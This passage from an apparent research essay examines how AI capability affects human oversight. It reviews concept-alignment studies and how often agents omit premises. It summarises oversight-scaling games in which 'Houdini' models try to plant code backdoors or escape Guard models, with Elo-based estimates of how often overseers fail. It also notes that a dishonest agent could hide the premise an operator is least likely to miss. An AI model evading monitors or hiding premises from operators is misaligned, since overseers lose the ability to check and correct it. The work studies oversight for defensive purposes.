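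*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) found that larger models were closer to people. Five models, the newest being GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from spoken stories on ten qualities, such as how much each word relates to movement or time. The models differed most from people on whether a word concerns living things, emotion or social life. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared three Google models of 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters on sarcasm, idioms and slang, and found that size had little effect on their similarity to people.

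All of these studies test concepts that people already have. A model could agree with people perfectly about lions and sarcasm and still use a flow pattern that no operator knows. Hewitt and colleagues expect more such cases. They accept that the gap may have seemed to narrow as machines approached human performance, but predict that superhuman machines will widen it, because by definition people don't yet know how to do what those machines can do.

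This is an argument rather than a measurement, and its weak point is that people who can't yet do something may still understand it when somebody shows them, as the AlphaZero study suggests. More capable agents will probably use more concepts that people lack, but they may also become better teachers. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by repeating the chess lessons with increasingly strong programs and recording how many examples people need to learn each new concept.

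### More premises, and a better idea of the listener

A more capable agent should be better at predicting what its operator doesn't know, but its proposals may also rest on more premises. Suppose a request depends on ten premises, and for each one the agent has a 5% chance of leaving it out when the operator needed it. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one needed premise is missing is

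$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Now suppose a better agent makes this mistake only 1% of the time but relies on 100 premises. The chance of at least one such mistake rises to 63%. To bring it back to 40%, the agent would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that an agent can get much better at judging its listener and still leave the listener worse informed.

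Some indirect evidence suggests that models get better at reasoning about what others know as they become more capable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play Mafia, a party game in which five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent. The opponent secretly eliminates a player each night, and everyone then discusses whom to vote out. To do well, a player has to work out what the others know and suspect. More capable models played both roles better, and capability helped villagers more than the hidden player. But the same skill could help a dishonest agent pick the premise whose absence its operator is least likely to notice.

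Explaining something also takes more than knowing what the listener lacks. In a small comparison using the proofs of Euclid by Li and colleagues, the human text cited about four definitions, axioms or earlier results per proof, Claude Opus 4.6 cited nearly eight, and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra cited more than ten. The newer models therefore stated more of what they relied on, at least when their instructions required them to list everything they used. However, GPT-6 Astra spent fewer words connecting each item it cited, about 35 compared with about 77 in the human text.

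Training can make explanations harder to follow even as answers improve. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. People with limited time to check its solutions made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model. The researchers then rewarded solutions that a much weaker model could check. People also found these easier to judge, although the model lost some accuracy.

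The earlier results on hints, unwritten reasoning and Google's accidental penalty also suggest that explanations will not automatically become more complete. So the premise gap could narrow or widen. More capable agents will be better able to close it, but they may not do so unless developers reward explanations that help people decide.

A direct test would be easy to run. An agent could write the request about the hot bearing twice, once for an operator who has just read the maintenance board and once for an operator who is back from a month's leave. An agent that adjusts to what its reader knows should explain the outage to the second operator and could omit that explanation for the first. Developers could run many such pairs on each new model to see whether newer models make this adjustment more reliably.

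### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels and colleagues used Mafia as one of four games to measure how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable. In each game, a model they call the *Houdini* tries to get past oversight, and another, the *Guard*, tries to stop it. They let models of different strengths play each other in both roles and gave each model two Elo ratings, one per role. As in chess, the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

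$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Here $E_H$ is the Houdini's rating and $E_G$ is the Guard's. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven.

They then compared these ratings with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once play is perfect. A simple counting game showed all three phases. The oversight games mostly showed the straight rise, with different slopes.

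| Game | What the Guard has to do | What happens as models become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent | Both roles improve, Guards faster |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | Guards improve, debaters stay level |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis stay roughly level |

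In Backdoor Code, the stronger Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

All the Guards were AI models. Human overseers don't improve with each new model release, so only the Houdini's line matters for them. If their results followed the same pattern, they would do steadily worse in Mafia and Backdoor Code but not in the other two games. But people can also get help from AI. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than either the assistant or the people alone.

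Engels and colleagues also calculated the chances of success for *nested scalable oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the final Houdini is 400 general points above the first Guard, both roles improve one point for each general point, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. With one step, the Houdini's extra ability cancels the Guard's advantage, so the Guard wins 50% of the time. With two steps, the Guard is 200 points ahead in each and wins both 58% of the time (0.76²). Three steps give 56%, so two is best. Without the initial advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

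The estimated best achievable success rate across a 400-point gap, based on the slopes from the experiments, was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's higher rate is barely above the 50% that a judge would score by guessing at random. All four estimates are extrapolations, because the weakest and strongest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart.

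A single success rate or Elo rating can't show which gap caused the failures, because it counts each one only as a loss. In Debate, the judge never saw the article that some of the questions were about, so a wrong verdict may reflect missing evidence. In Backdoor Code, the Guard could see the whole program, so it may have failed because the trick was unfamiliar or because it couldn't trace what the code did.

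Suppose two Guards each lose 40 games out of 100 to the same Houdini. The first loses 35 because it can't see some evidence and five because it lacks a concept. For the second, those numbers are reversed. They have the same rating, but access to the evidence could raise the first Guard's wins from 60 to 95 and the second's only to 65. The overall success rate could also stay level while one gap shrank and another grew, for example if stronger agents stated their premises better but used more unfamiliar concepts.

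Researchers could separate the gaps by having people act as Guards, testing the three remedies against agents of several strengths, and plotting how much each remedy helps as the agents get stronger. If access to the evidence helped less against stronger agents while lessons helped more, that would be good evidence that the conceptual gap was growing.
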